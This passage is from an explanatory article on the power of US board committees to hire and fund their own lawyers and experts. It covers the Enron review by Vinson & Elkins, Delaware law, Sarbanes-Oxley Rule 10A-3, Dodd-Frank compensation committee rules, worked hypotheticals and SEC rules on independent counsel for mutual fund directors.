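# The power of board committees to hire their own lawyers and experts

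## Why a board committee may need advisers of its own

A board committee is a group of directors to whom a company's full board has given a defined task and powers. In the United States, some of these committees may choose, instruct and dismiss their own lawyers and other experts without asking the company's managers (the adviser power), and the company must pay the bill (the funding duty). Since 2002, federal law has required both for the audit committee, which oversees financial reporting and the outside auditor, at most companies with shares on a US stock exchange. Other committees may get the adviser power from a stock exchange's rules or from their own board, or they may not have it.

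### Who runs a US company

Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's board of directors manages its business or directs the people who do. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove them, with or without a reason. In practice, the officers (the chief executive, the finance chief and so on) and their staff run the business, not the shareholders or most directors. These officers and staff are called "management", and they hold nearly all the information about the company.

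A board's job is to review strategy, choose and pay the senior executives, oversee the accounts and the auditor, and judge how the company is doing, according to *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations on the energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001. Herbert Winokur, who had chaired Enron's finance committee, told the senators that a director's role is a "part-time job". The report found that Enron's 15 directors held five regular meetings a year and spent between two hours and two days preparing for each. A director typically sat on three committees, whose meetings lasted an hour or two. Committee chairmen worked out their agendas with management by telephone, management supplied the briefing papers, and the directors had routine contact with fewer than a dozen senior officers. The directors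 did not make a practice of meeting without management present.

Enron's meeting schedule was probably not so unusual. A few years before the company collapsed, Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, complained about audit committees that met only a few times a year and reviewed the accounts only superficially, according to the magazine CFO.

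Boards divide their work among committees. Enron's board had an executive committee for urgent business and four others for finance, audit, pay and the nomination of directors. A written charter usually sets each committee's duties and powers. The audit committee has the longest history of outside regulation. The New York Stock Exchange first required one, made up of independent directors, in 1978, according to the *Audit Committee Guide* (2024) by the New York law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. An independent director has none of the ties to management that the relevant rule forbids, but may still rely on management for information. The guide acknowledges that audit committees will depend to some extent on the company's finance executives even for information about the qualifications of the auditor, whose job is to check those executives' work.

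### When management supplies the facts and the lawyers

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an accountant at Enron, wrote to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that she feared the company would collapse in accounting scandals. Her letter concerned deals between Enron and partnerships that its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran on the side. Lay gave the letter to the general counsel (the company's chief in-house lawyer), James Derrick, and they decided to have Enron's regular outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, look into her concerns. The firm had worked on some of the deals, and Watkins had warned Lay against using it for that reason, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vinson & Elkins' Turn in the Enron Spotlight* recounted. Lay and Derrick saw the drawback but thought a firm that already knew the matter would be quicker.

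Derrick and the firm then agreed on what the review would leave out. The firm recorded these limits in a letter to Derrick, which is reprinted in Baird and Picker's *Enron* (2002). The lawyers would not second-guess the accounting advice of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, or analyse each transaction in detail. Apart from two Andersen partners, they would interview only people who still worked at Enron. Within those limits the lawyers chose their own documents and witnesses. At Lay's and Derrick's request they briefed the chairman of the audit committee, and in early October they briefed the whole committee. On October 15 they put in writing their conclusion that the facts did not justify a wider investigation by independent lawyers and auditors. The next day Enron announced a charge of about $1 billion, and less than seven weeks later it filed for bankruptcy.

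A committee of directors later investigated Enron with its own lawyers and accountants. Its report, which Baird and Picker also reprint, called the result of the Vinson & Elkins review "largely predetermined" by its scope and process. The report explained that the committee had found the worst problems only by examining the transactions in detail and discussing them with accounting advisers, and that the Vinson & Elkins review had excluded both steps.

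The review could fail even if nobody lied to the audit committee. The committee heard from a respected law firm, but it had no say in choosing the firm or the question the firm was to answer.

The example has limits, though. An independent review in August 2001 would have come too late to prevent the deals that most worried Watkins, which were already complete except for their unwinding. The directors had also known a good deal for years. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Andersen had told the audit committee in February 1999 that some of Enron's accounting carried a high risk of breaking the rules, and that no director asked for a second opinion. A committee's own advisers can do little for it if its members are content not to ask questions.

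### Whose lawyers they are

A general counsel is the company's lawyer, not simply management's. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023), a model for the states' rules of legal ethics, a lawyer whom an organization employs or retains represents the organization itself, acting through the people authorized to act for it. *Issuer as client*, an SEC rule in the Code of Federal Regulations for lawyers who practise before the agency, likewise provides that a lawyer may work with officers and directors every day without their becoming clients. Formally, then, the chief executive has no greater claim to the company's lawyers than the audit committee does.

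A company can instruct a lawyer only through people, usually its managers. Under the comments to the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client*, the lawyer ordinarily goes along with the decisions of those who act for the organization. But a lawyer who knows that someone in the company is breaking the law, in a way likely to do the company substantial injury, must act in the company's best interest, which normally means taking the matter to a higher authority in the company. This duty applies only when the lawyer knows of a legal violation. A committee usually wants help before it can tell whether anything is wrong, or with a question of judgment where no law is at stake.

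A general counsel is usually a member of senior management and reports to the chief executive. The company's outside law firm gets its assignments from the general counsel and wants more of them. Either may have advised on the decision that the committee now has to examine, as Vinson & Elkins had. Even an entirely honest lawyer in that position may be a poor choice to say that the earlier advice was mistaken. The committee needs a lawyer who takes the scope of the work from the committee, reports to it first, and has no earlier opinion to defend. The same applies to accountants, bankers and engineers.

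### What Delaware law already allowed

Delaware law already let boards authorize committees to hire their own advisers. Under Section 141(c) of the Delaware Code, a board can form committees of one or more directors. With few exceptions, a board resolution or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) can give a committee any of the board's powers over the business. At companies formed since July 1996, a committee may not change the bylaws or approve matters that the statute requires shareholders to vote on, other than the election or removal of directors. Since a board can hire a lawyer for the company, and the exceptions do not cover hiring one, it can let a committee do so.

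Section 141(e) sets out when directors may safely act on an adviser's advice. A director who relies in good faith on an outside person's report is fully protected if the director reasonably believes the subject is within that person's professional or expert competence, and if the company, or someone acting for it, selected the person with reasonable care. According to Uebler (2020), Delaware directors have had this kind of protection for more than six decades, so the rule was already decades old by 2002.

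The same sentence of the statute also protects directors who rely on the company's own officers and employees. A director who accepts the finance chief's word in good faith seems as well protected as one who pays for a second opinion, though good faith would presumably be harder to show if the director knew that the finance chief stood to gain. Section 141(e) therefore makes it safe for directors to use an outside expert but gives them little reason to hire one.

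In October 1999, the SEC was proposing that audit committees make a public statement about the accounts. Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz's *Audit Committees* (1999), a memo on the proposal, warned that a committee facing significant issues might want independent legal and accounting advice before making the statement.

The Delaware default gave a committee no guaranteed budget and no right it could assert against management. Section 141 contains no provision for paying a committee's advisers. The board's resolution set the limits of the committee's powers, and the same board, often with the chief executive on it, could narrow them at its next meeting. If the resolution did not cover advisers, the committee had to ask. It would naturally ask the managers who controlled the company's payments, or the general counsel, who might well suggest the firm the company already used. A board that supported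 its committee could fix all of this with one vote. The gap mattered when the board did not support the committee, or when the directors found it awkward to ask.

### The Blue Ribbon Committee and the scandals

That awkwardness was a known problem by the late 1990s. In September 1998 Levitt gave a speech against adjusting the accounts to produce the profits managers want to report, which the SEC's *Fact Sheet* on the rules that followed calls "earnings management". The New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers, which then owned the Nasdaq market, responded by sponsoring an eleven-member panel, the Blue Ribbon Committee on Improving the Effectiveness of Corporate Audit Committees. It reported in February 1999.

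The panel made ten recommendations, which the law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering summarized a month later in *Blue Ribbon Committee on Improving the Effectiveness of Corporate Audit Committees* (1999). It said that at all but the smaller listed companies, every member of the audit committee should be independent and able to read financial statements, and at least one should have expertise in finance or accounting. At the time, by a newspaper's count, about 125 of 860 public companies had current or former insiders on the committee. The panel also said that each committee should have a written charter, and that the outside auditor should answer to the board and the committee. It wanted the committee to meet regularly with the company's internal auditors, so that such conversations would no longer suggest "treason against management".

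None of the ten recommendations gave an audit committee its own lawyers or a budget. The panel recognized that committees depended on management and the outside auditor for much of their information, and it proposed franker discussion with the auditor as the remedy. Some thought even this programme went too far. The SEC and the exchanges adopted much of it in December 1999, and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz's *SEC Adopts Final Rules and Approves NYSE Rules on Audit Committee Effectiveness* (1999) noted with approval that they had dropped the more extreme proposals.

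Enron was a fair test of the remedy, because its audit committee had a charter and a chairman who had been an accounting professor. On February 5, 2001, senior Andersen partners met to discuss their worries about Enron, including Fastow's partnerships, and reportedly decided to suggest that a special committee of directors review those deals. A week later, two of the same partners met with Enron's audit committee, apparently with no managers present for part of the time. The report of the directors' later investigation, which Baird and Picker reprint, found no evidence that the partners raised the matter. A private meeting with the auditor helps a committee only to the extent that the auditor is willing to speak openly, and Andersen was selling consulting services to Enron's management while it audited the accounts.

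Enron's bankruptcy, and the false accounts that the telephone company WorldCom admitted to in June 2002, pushed Congress to act. On July 8, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published recommendations on the independence of directors, the expertise of the audit committee's chair and the committee's power to hire and fire the auditor, but they did not mention lawyers for the committee itself. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, according to the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys*. The Act gave the audit committees of listed companies the power to hire their own advisers and required the companies to pay for them.

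### Where a committee's power comes from

A committee's power to hire its own advisers can come from four sources: a statute such as Sarbanes-Oxley, a listing rule, a charter or a board resolution. These differ mainly in who can revoke the power.

A company's board must comply with a statute, and only the legislature can repeal it. A listing rule is a condition that a stock exchange sets, with the SEC's approval, for trading a company's shares there. It doesn't bind companies that list elsewhere or not at all. A charter is normally the board's own document, and it adds little if it only repeats what a statute requires. If it gives the power to hire advisers to a committee that no outside rule covers, such as one for safety or technology, that power lasts only as long as the board wants. A resolution is a single decision of the board. Boards commonly use one to set up a special committee,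 a temporary group of directors without a conflict who handle one deal, lawsuit or investigation. The resolution can give the committee as much power to hire advisers as any statute does, or it can leave advisers out.

A company can give a committee firmer authority than a charter provides by writing it into the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code allows the certificate to move powers away from the board, and directors ordinarily cannot amend the certificate without shareholder approval. Because stock exchange rules don't apply to a private company, its committees' authority will often depend entirely on the certificate, the charter and the resolution.

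The number of committees that have this power does not show how often they use it, because a clause about advisers is easy to add to a charter and a committee that hires a law firm does not usually have to announce it. It is also unclear whether a power of this kind covers permanent staff. Congress wrote the 2002 provision for audit committees with accounting scandals in mind, and the lawyers and accountants in the Enron affair were retained advisers, outsiders who come in for a task and leave when it is done. Directors of a company that develops AI systems face a continuing version of the same information problem, because managers with a product to release also run the safety tests and explain the results for each new model. A law firm on a three-month engagement is not much help with that. The directors might do better with board technical staff, meaning engineers or scientists who work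 continuously for the board or a committee and whom only it can dismiss.

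## What the law gives committees of listed companies

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets audit committees hire their own advisers and requires the company to fund them. Stock exchanges apply the section through their listing rules, so a company that does not comply can lose its listing. A 2010 statute gives compensation committees, which set executives' pay, a similar power with more exceptions. Neither statute covers a committee for risk, safety or technology.

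### From the statute to the stock exchange

Section 301 added subsection 10A(m), on audit committees, to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main federal statute on securities trading. The subsection, now in § 78j–1 of the U.S. Code, gave the SEC 270 days to make the exchanges refuse to list any company that did not meet five requirements. The committee's members must be independent directors. The committee must choose, pay and oversee the outside auditor, and it must set up a channel for complaints about the accounts, including anonymous ones from employees. The other two requirements are that the committee has the power to hire advisers, in paragraph (5), and that the company provides funding, in paragraph (6).

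The SEC adopted Rule 10A-3 in April 2003 to carry this out. The eCFR's current text, *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, keeps the statute's wording on advisers almost unchanged and adds one item to the funding duty. The exchanges had until December 1, 2003 to get their own rules approved. Most US companies had to comply by their first annual meeting after January 15, 2004 or by October 31, 2004, whichever came first. Small and foreign companies had until July 2005.

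The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), the release that accompanied Rule 10A-3, explains that an exchange could satisfy the SEC simply by requiring its listed companies to comply with the rule, or could require more. For the audit committee's powers, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq both refer companies back to the SEC's rule, in NYSE Section 303A.06 and Nasdaq Rule 5605(c)(3). The committee's power to hire advisers therefore depends, at both exchanges, on a short provision that Congress wrote in 2002.

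### What the words cover

Under the statute and the rule, an audit committee may hire "independent counsel and other advisers" whenever it "determines" that "its duties" call for them. The committee itself therefore decides whether it needs help. It does not have to persuade the finance chief that the company's own staff could not do the work, or ask the general counsel for a recommendation.

An audit committee's duties limit which advisers it can hire. The Exchange Act defines the committee by its purpose, which is to oversee the company's accounting, its financial reporting and the audit of its accounts. Hiring a lawyer to investigate whether the sales team booked revenue too early plainly serves that purpose, while hiring a banker to advise on a takeover bid probably does not. Neither the statute nor the rule settles whether "its duties" includes tasks that a board has added to the committee's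 charter, such as cybersecurity. The ordinary meaning of the words favours including them, since a duty under a charter is still a duty, but Congress was legislating about accounts, which favours a narrower reading.

The law does not list the professions that count as "other advisers". The SEC mentioned experts in particular areas of accounting, and outsiders who could investigate questions about financial reporting or compliance with the securities laws, but it did not limit the power to them. An engineer could qualify, for example, if the committee doubted management's estimate of how many years the machines in a data centre would last. That estimate determines how much of the machines' cost the company charges against profit each year.

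Neither the statute nor Rule 10A-3 defines "independent" counsel for audit committees, although the SEC has a definition for the lawyers who advise mutual fund directors. According to a footnote in the 2003 release, a committee may still consult the company's in-house lawyers or the company's regular outside firm, and need not hire independent counsel at all. Enron's choice of Vinson & Elkins in 2001 would not in itself have broken the rule if the audit committee had been free to hire someone else.

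Congress authorized committees to hire advisers but did not require them to do so. Company lawyers have a reason to keep charters equally permissive. Wachtell Lipton advises companies to limit audit committee charters to what is truly necessary and feasible, because if a charter requires an action and the committee never takes it, the omission may count as evidence of a lack of due care. A charter can avoid that risk by allowing the committee to hire advisers without promising, for example, an outside review every year.

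Under the funding paragraph, the company must provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee". The committee therefore decides the amount. Without the words after "appropriate", the finance chief could argue about how much that was. The committee makes the decision "in its capacity as a committee of the board of directors", so its members owe a director's duties of care and loyalty when they spend the company's money.

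The SEC gave two reasons for this. A committee that needed management's consent to pay its advisers could not do its job objectively. And if the advisers relied on management for their fees, they might hold back, and both they and the committee would be less willing to take up a disagreement with management.

The statute covers only the auditor's and advisers' fees. Rule 10A-3 adds the committee's "ordinary administrative expenses" that are necessary or appropriate to its duties. The rule gives no examples, but travel, a meeting room and some secretarial help would presumably count. The word "ordinary" makes the clause a poor basis for paying a team of specialists.

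The funding paragraph also refers to advisers "employed by" the committee, by which Congress probably meant only "hired", not "on salary". The same paragraph describes the outside auditor as "employed by" the company, and an audit firm is not on its client's payroll.

### What commenters asked for in 2003

The SEC received more than 185 responses to its proposal. Most of the argument was about foreign companies and who counts as independent, and only a few dozen comments dealt with advisers and funding. Minton (2003) counted those comments by position in *Summary of Comments*, a staff paper the SEC prepared before it adopted the rule.

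Eight commenters supported the adviser power as proposed. Two wanted the SEC to define "independent" counsel, or at least to give guidance that it meant independent of the company. The SEC did not define the term.

Commenters disagreed more about how much a committee could pay its advisers. Six opposed any limit, arguing that the full board would naturally monitor the spending. One wanted the board to be able to set reasonable limits, because directors cannot give up oversight altogether. Two wanted the rule to require "reasonable" compensation, as judged by the board, and one wanted the board to ratify the payments.

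The SEC turned down all of these requests and set no limit. It reported that the overwhelming majority of commenters opposed limits, which they said would defeat the purpose of the requirement, and that they trusted the committee members' legal duties and the board's general oversight to prevent abuse. The staff counted six commenters against limits and four requests for the board to have some say, which looks closer than an overwhelming majority, though not all four requests amounted to a cap.

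The rule leaves some doubt about whether the full board can limit the audit committee's spending. An instruction attached to the rule explains that its requirements divide responsibility "between the audit committee and management", and does not mention disputes between the committee and the other directors. On the wording of the funding clause, a board that capped the committee's spending would seem to break the rule. But the board can still question the committee and can ordinarily change its membership. A determined board could therefore get round the funding clause by replacing independent directors, probably in the middle of a dispute over the accounts.

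The SEC added the clause on administrative expenses at the request of the American Bar Association, which pointed out that the proposal covered the cost of advisers but not the committee's own running costs. Another commenter asked the SEC to confirm that a company officer could still make the payments. The SEC did not address this in the release's discussion of funding. The company only has to "provide for" the funding, so an officer can presumably still send the money once the committee has set the amount, which leaves management some room to delay.

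### What happens on a breach

The formal sanction is delisting. It comes at the end of a procedure that gives the company several chances to avoid it.

Under Rule 10A-3, a company must promptly notify its exchange after one of its executive officers becomes aware of a material breach. The exchange must then give the company an opportunity to fix the breach before it delists the shares. The SEC thought that the exchanges' existing delisting procedures, with notice, a hearing and an appeal, would generally be enough. Some commenters asked for a fixed period, such as 30 or 90 days. The SEC let each exchange decide how long companies would have, but it expected definite time limits and did not allow the exchanges to use this period as a long-term waiver. It also declined to make companies confirm their compliance at regular intervals, though two exchanges said they already required this or planned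 to.

If a committee member stops being independent for reasons outside the member's reasonable control, an exchange may let that person stay on the committee until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever ends sooner. In the release's example, the member is a partner in a law firm, and the company buys one of the firm's clients.

These rules work better when a committee has the wrong members than when its bills go unpaid. The company's duty to notify the exchange begins only when an executive officer learns of the breach, and in a fee dispute an executive officer may be the person refusing to pay. Delisting would also hurt the shareholders the committee is supposed to protect, so an exchange has good reason to accept almost any late payment as a cure. Neither Section 10A(m) nor Rule 10A-3 provides a way for the committee to make the company pay, such as applying to a court. The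 rule probably helps a committee most by settling the argument inside the company, because the general counsel can tell the finance chief that the law requires payment.

### Compensation and nominating committees

Congress used the same method in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis. Section 952 added Section 10C to the Exchange Act, and the SEC implemented it in 2012 with Rule 10C-1, published in *Listing Standards for Compensation Committees*.

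*Compensation committees*, the section of the U.S. Code that now contains the statute, lets a compensation committee retain a pay consultant, lawyer or other adviser "in its sole discretion". The committee is directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing them. The company must provide the funding the committee determines is appropriate to pay them "reasonable compensation". The SEC refused to put "reasonable" in the audit committee rule in 2003, but Congress included it in this statute. The difference may be small in practice because the committee still determines the funding, but a finance chief can cite the word when objecting to a fee as excessive.

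The statute also makes clear that the committee need not follow the advice it buys. And it adds a step that audit committees do not have. Before choosing an adviser, the committee must consider six factors, which Deloitte's *Requirements Under Section 10C* reproduces with the rest of the rule:

- other services that the adviser's firm provides to the company
- the company's fees as a share of the firm's revenue
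- the firm's policies for preventing conflicts of interest
- business or personal ties between the adviser and a member of the committee
- any shares in the company that the adviser owns
- business or personal ties between the adviser, or the adviser's firm, and an executive officer

Congress listed the first five and the SEC added the sixth, which deals most directly with management's influence. The committee doesn't have to apply the list to the company's in-house lawyers.

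Once the committee has considered the factors, it may hire an adviser who fails all of them. The SEC's order approving the NYSE's new rules, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2013), records that the exchange amended its proposal to make this explicit. Nasdaq's rules work the same way, according to a note by the law firm Hinckley Allen. Directors must find out about an adviser's conflicts, but they decide how much the conflicts matter. They may, for example, hire a consultant who also runs the company's pension plan, as long as they have considered that conflict first.

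Compensation committees at NYSE companies had power over pay consultants before Dodd-Frank. The SEC's order quotes an earlier NYSE provision that the charter should give the committee "sole authority to retain and terminate the consulting firm", including authority to approve its fees. The new NYSE rule, effective from July 2013, extended this power to lawyers and other advisers. It also required the charter to include the power, the funding for advisers and the list of factors to consider when choosing them.

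The NYSE has a narrower provision for the nominating committee, which picks candidates for the board. Under the commentary to Section 303A.04 of its manual, the committee's charter should give it sole authority to hire and dismiss search firms that look for director candidates, and to approve their fees. No federal statute requires this provision, so the exchange could drop it with the SEC's approval. The provision covers only search firms, so a nominating committee that wanted its own lawyer to look into a candidate's background would need a wider clause in its charter.

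Dodd-Frank also requires companies subject to Section 10C to disclose, in the papers for their annual meetings, whether the compensation committee used a pay consultant and whether the work raised a conflict of interest. Rule 10A-3 has no such requirement for an audit committee's advisers, so it produces no record of how committees use their right to hire them. In 2003 the SEC asked for data on what the new requirements would cost, including advisers' fees, and received none. Charters, company filings and surveys are better evidence of that use.

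### Who is left out

Section 10A(m) applies only to companies with securities listed on an exchange. It doesn't cover private companies, or companies that file regular reports with the SEC but whose shares trade only through dealers' quotation systems such as the Pink Sheets. A company with listed bonds but no listed shares is covered unless its parent already complies. The SEC applied the rule to companies of every size because, it noted, accounting fraud occurs at small companies too.

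When a company goes public, only one member of its audit committee has to pass the federal independence tests on the first day. A majority must pass them after 90 days, and all members after a year. But the committee's power to hire advisers and the company's duty to fund them apply from the day of listing, so the committee can hire its own lawyers before all its members are independent.

The compensation committee rule has wider gaps. Rule 10C-1 exempts what the SEC calls smaller reporting companies. The NYSE excuses these companies only from considering the six factors, while Nasdaq, according to Hinckley Allen, excuses them from all the adviser requirements. The rule also gives the power to hire advisers only to a committee. Independent directors who oversee pay without forming a committee must still consider the factors before choosing an adviser, but the rule does not give them the authority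 to hire one or company money to pay for it.

Committees for risk, safety or technology appear nowhere in either statute or either SEC rule.

A controlled company is a listed company in which one person, group or other company has more than half the votes for directors. It is exempt from all of Rule 10C-1, so federal law does not give its compensation committee, if it has one, the power to hire advisers or the funding to pay them, and the committee need not consider the six factors. The textbook appendix *Sarbanes-Oxley and Other Recent Reforms* explains that the exchanges also excuse a controlled company from having a majority of independent directors on its board. The exchanges do not require it to have independent compensation and nominating committees either, so the NYSE's provision on search firms does not apply to it.

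The audit committee rule still binds a controlled company in full. Section 10A(m) covers "any security of an issuer" and has no exception based on who owns the company. It lets the SEC exempt particular relationships from the independence tests but does not mention exempting controlled companies from the adviser power. When Congress exempted controlled companies in 2010, it wrote the exemption into the statute.

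According to Minton's summary, one commenter asked the SEC to fully or partly exempt subsidiaries whose majority shareholder was itself a company reporting to the SEC. The commenter argued that minority shareholders knew who was in charge, and that a parent that fell out with its subsidiary's independent audit committee might struggle to control the subsidiary or prepare group accounts. The SEC exempted subsidiaries that had listed only debt or similar securities, if the parent complied. A subsidiary that lists its own ordinary shares must comply, to protect its public shareholders. The rule seems meant to allow the kind of disagreement that worried the commenter.

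A founder with 60 percent of the votes can elect the directors who sit on the audit committee, and can usually remove them. The founder cannot sit on it, because Rule 10A-3 excludes anyone who controls the company. The committee has the same legal right to hire a law firm as one at any other listed company, though its members may need more courage to use it.

| Committee | Outside rule on advisers | Who decides the adviser's fee | Does the rule bind a controlled company? |
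|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | SEC Rule 10A-3 | The committee | Yes |
| Compensation | SEC Rule 10C-1 | The committee, for "reasonable compensation" | No |
| Nominating | NYSE provision, for search firms only | The committee, under its charter | No |
| Risk, safety or technology | None in these rules | Whoever the charter or the board names | There is no rule to apply |

### A $3 million review, and a request for engineers

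Suppose a company listed on the NYSE makes warehouse robots. An employee writes anonymously to the audit committee that the sales department has been recording orders as revenue before the robots leave the factory. The committee wants a law firm and forensic accountants, who reconstruct transactions from the underlying records, to go through two years of contracts. The work would cost an estimated $3 million. The finance chief thinks this is absurd and proposes that the company's auditor look at the contracts instead for $300,000.

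The committee can go ahead with the review. The complaint concerns the accounts, so the review is within the committee's duties, and the committee decides whether it is necessary. The committee also chooses the firms and signs the engagement letters. The auditor is a doubtful choice in any case, because Section 10A(g) bars an auditor from providing an audit client with legal or expert services unrelated to the audit. The auditor may also have approved the revenue in question.

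The finance chief can try to persuade the committee to spend less, but if it still wants the full review, the company must provide the $3 million. The finance chief may well be right about the price. Committee members have a duty to spend the company's money with care, and a sensible chairman would ask the law firm whether a sample of contracts would do.

If the finance chief still withholds the payment, the committee would normally go to the chief executive and then to the full board, which can order it. If nobody pays, the company is in breach and its executives know it. One of them must then make sure the exchange is notified, and few finance chiefs would want to explain that notice. The company could still cure the breach by paying.

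Rule 10A-3 would help a committee less if the finance chief paid its advisers promptly but obstructed their work, because the rule does not cover access to documents or interviews with employees. For those, the committee relies on state law, its charter and the support of the rest of the board.

Suppose the same company's safety committee has read three reports of robots failing to stop when a worker stepped in front of them. Management's engineers blame the warehouses. The committee wants to hire two engineers of its own, for $800,000, to test the braking software for a year, and the finance chief objects again.

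This time the committee can't rely on a statute or listing rule to answer the objection, so it has to look at its charter. If the board gave it the power to hire advisers and a budget for them, the committee can hire the engineers, at least as outside advisers, and the finance chief must take the complaint to the board, which may change the charter. If the charter allows advisers but does not mention money, the committee can choose its engineers but may still be unable to pay them. If the charter mentions neither, the committee has to ask for a resolution from the board or for money from management, whose work the engineers would be checking.

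The audit committee might be able to help by hiring engineers. A dangerous fault could lead to a recall, and the accounts may have to include a reserve for the cost, so the committee could ask engineers whether management's figure was realistic. The engineers would be "other advisers", and the company would have to pay them. But their task would be to help the committee assess an accounting estimate, and they might do that without finding out how to make the robots stop. The board could instead assign product safety to the audit committee and rely on a broad reading of "its duties". The wording allows that reading but doesn't guarantee it, and the committee would then have to oversee the braking software as well as the accounts.

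## What the SEC requires of mutual fund directors' counsel and staff

SEC rules let the independent directors of a mutual fund hire employees as well as outside advisers, while audit committees do not clearly have the power to hire employees. The SEC has also defined when a lawyer is independent enough to represent these directors, which it declined to do for audit committees. But the rules do not require a fund to pay whatever its directors decide to spend. Most of these rules are conditions that a fund must meet before it can do certain kinds of business.

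### A fund and its adviser

A mutual fund is a pool of investments owned by the people who hold its shares. It has a board of directors but usually no employees. A separate company, the investment adviser, sets up the fund, chooses its investments and runs it day to day in return for a fee. The adviser has its own shareholders, who may want a high fee while the fund's investors want a low one, as the SEC noted in *Role of Independent Directors of Investment Companies* (2001), the release that accompanied its rules on directors' lawyers.

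To police this conflict, the Investment Company Act of 1940 relies heavily on the fund's independent directors, who must not have certain ties to the fund or the adviser. A majority of them must approve the adviser's contract, including the fee, and must reapprove it every year after the first two. They must request the information they need to judge the terms, and the adviser must supply it. The board can also end the contract. In Japan, by contrast, funds had no boards at the time of the 2001 release, and the Ministry of Finance approved their terms and supervised them.

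Fund directors and the adviser are on opposite sides of a contract, whereas an audit committee and the managers it oversees work for the same company. The directors have to negotiate the fee with the adviser, which holds nearly all the facts. The SEC's *Investment Company Governance* (2004) calls this the adviser's "monopoly over information about the fund". If the directors' lawyer also works for the adviser, the lawyer has clients on both sides of the negotiation.

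### Conditions attached to exemptions

The SEC has regulated fund directors' counsel through its power to grant exemptions, and has never ordered directors to hire lawyers. The 1940 Act bans many transactions in which an adviser could gain at the fund's expense, but the SEC has adopted rules that permit some of them if the directors supervise them. One rule lets a fund trade securities with another client of its adviser. Another lets it pay commissions to a broker affiliated with the adviser, and rule 12b-1 lets it spend its investors' money on selling more of its shares.

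In January 2001 the SEC added three conditions to ten of these rules, which it calls the Exemptive Rules. A fund that relies on any of the ten must have a majority of independent directors on its board. Its independent directors must select and nominate any new ones, and any lawyer who represents them must be an "independent legal counsel". Funds had until July 2002 to comply.

A fund can avoid the conditions by giving up the exemptions, but few do. The SEC's staff assumed in 2004 that about 90 percent of funds relied on at least one Exemptive Rule. A December 2023 notice in the Federal Register repeats the assumption, which gives 2,909 of 3,232 funds. Three commenters on the original proposal complained that the SEC was in effect regulating every fund and should have asked Congress to change the law. They were more or less right that the conditions would reach every fund, but a court later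 upheld the SEC's method.

Directors satisfy the condition on lawyers even if they have no lawyer. The SEC had asked whether it should require them to hire one, and the ten commenters who answered were evenly split. Two commenters thought it would be anomalous to restrict directors' choice of lawyer without requiring them to have one. The SEC left the decision to the directors and predicted that many would hire a lawyer.

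Independent directors may also take advice from the fund's lawyer, or even the adviser's, and under the 2001 release this does not make that person their own lawyer. The SEC only cautioned directors that they then have no counsel of their own. A board that hires no lawyer can therefore take advice from the adviser's lawyer without breaking the condition, even though hiring a lawyer with serious conflicts would break it.

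### How the directors decide that a lawyer is independent

SEC rule 0-1(a)(6) defines independent legal counsel, and its current text is in the eCFR's *Definition of terms used in this part*. The definition first covers the lawyer's work for those who run the fund: the adviser, the principal underwriter (which sells the fund's shares), the administrator (which manages the fund's business affairs), and any company that controls them, is controlled by them, or shares an owner with them.

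The directors must look back to the beginning of the fund's last two completed fiscal years, a period of at least two years and sometimes nearly three. If the fund's fiscal year is the calendar year, directors who choose a lawyer in October 2026 must consider work since January 2024. They must also consider work by the lawyer's partners and employees, so in practice they are examining a whole firm.

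Past work for the adviser does not in itself disqualify a lawyer. A majority of the independent directors must determine that the work was "sufficiently limited" that it is unlikely to harm the lawyer's professional judgment, and they must record their reasons in the minutes. The determination has to be reasonable. The 2001 release suggests that they consider:

- whether the work is still going on
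- whether the matter was minor or substantial
- whether the client was the fund, the adviser or a more distant affiliate
- how long the work lasted
- how much the firm depends on the income
- whether the work had to do with mutual funds
- whether the same individual would now advise the directors

The list is neither compulsory nor complete. But the SEC did not think directors could ordinarily approve a lawyer whose firm represented both them and the adviser in negotiating the advisory contract or in a similarly important matter. Work for the fund itself needs no such review, because the SEC considers the interests of a fund and its independent directors nearly always the same.

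The lawyer must also promise to give the directors the information they need, and to update it promptly when the lawyer takes on new work for the adviser's side or materially increases existing work. The directors may rely on this information unless they know, or have reason to believe, that it is materially false or incomplete. They must repeat their determination at least once a year.

If the directors learn between annual reviews that their lawyer has a new conflict, the lawyer still counts as independent for up to three months. Suppose the directors in the October 2026 example choose a firm whose only relevant work was an office lease for the adviser's parent company. The following February, the firm merges with the law firm that negotiates the adviser's contracts with its funds, and the lawyer tells the directors on March 1. They have until June 1 to make a new determination or replace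 the lawyer, and under the SEC's guidance they should probably start looking for a replacement.

The three months begin when the directors receive the information. If the lawyer does not tell them about the merger, the period does not start and the fund keeps its exemptions. That is fair to the fund, but the rule then depends a good deal on the lawyer's honesty.

The SEC means something different by independence for a lawyer than for an auditor, who is supposed to be impartial. A lawyer is supposed to take the client's side with some zeal, and independence means only that ties to other people do not interfere with that.

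### The objections of the bar and the industry

The SEC's original proposal, from October 1999, was stricter. A lawyer who had done no work for the adviser's side during the look-back period would have qualified. Otherwise, the directors would have had to find that the work was "so limited" that it would not affect the lawyer's ability to give them impartial, objective and unbiased advice.

The SEC received 142 letters on the whole package, 86 of them from independent directors. SEC staff members Browning, Hahn and colleagues (2000) counted the arguments in *Outline of Comments on Proposed Rules Regarding the Role of Independent Directors*. Forty-three commenters said advice from an independent lawyer was useful and important. Fifty, including 34 independent directors, said the directors should choose the lawyer without the SEC's help. The two views are compatible, and some commenters may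 well have held both.

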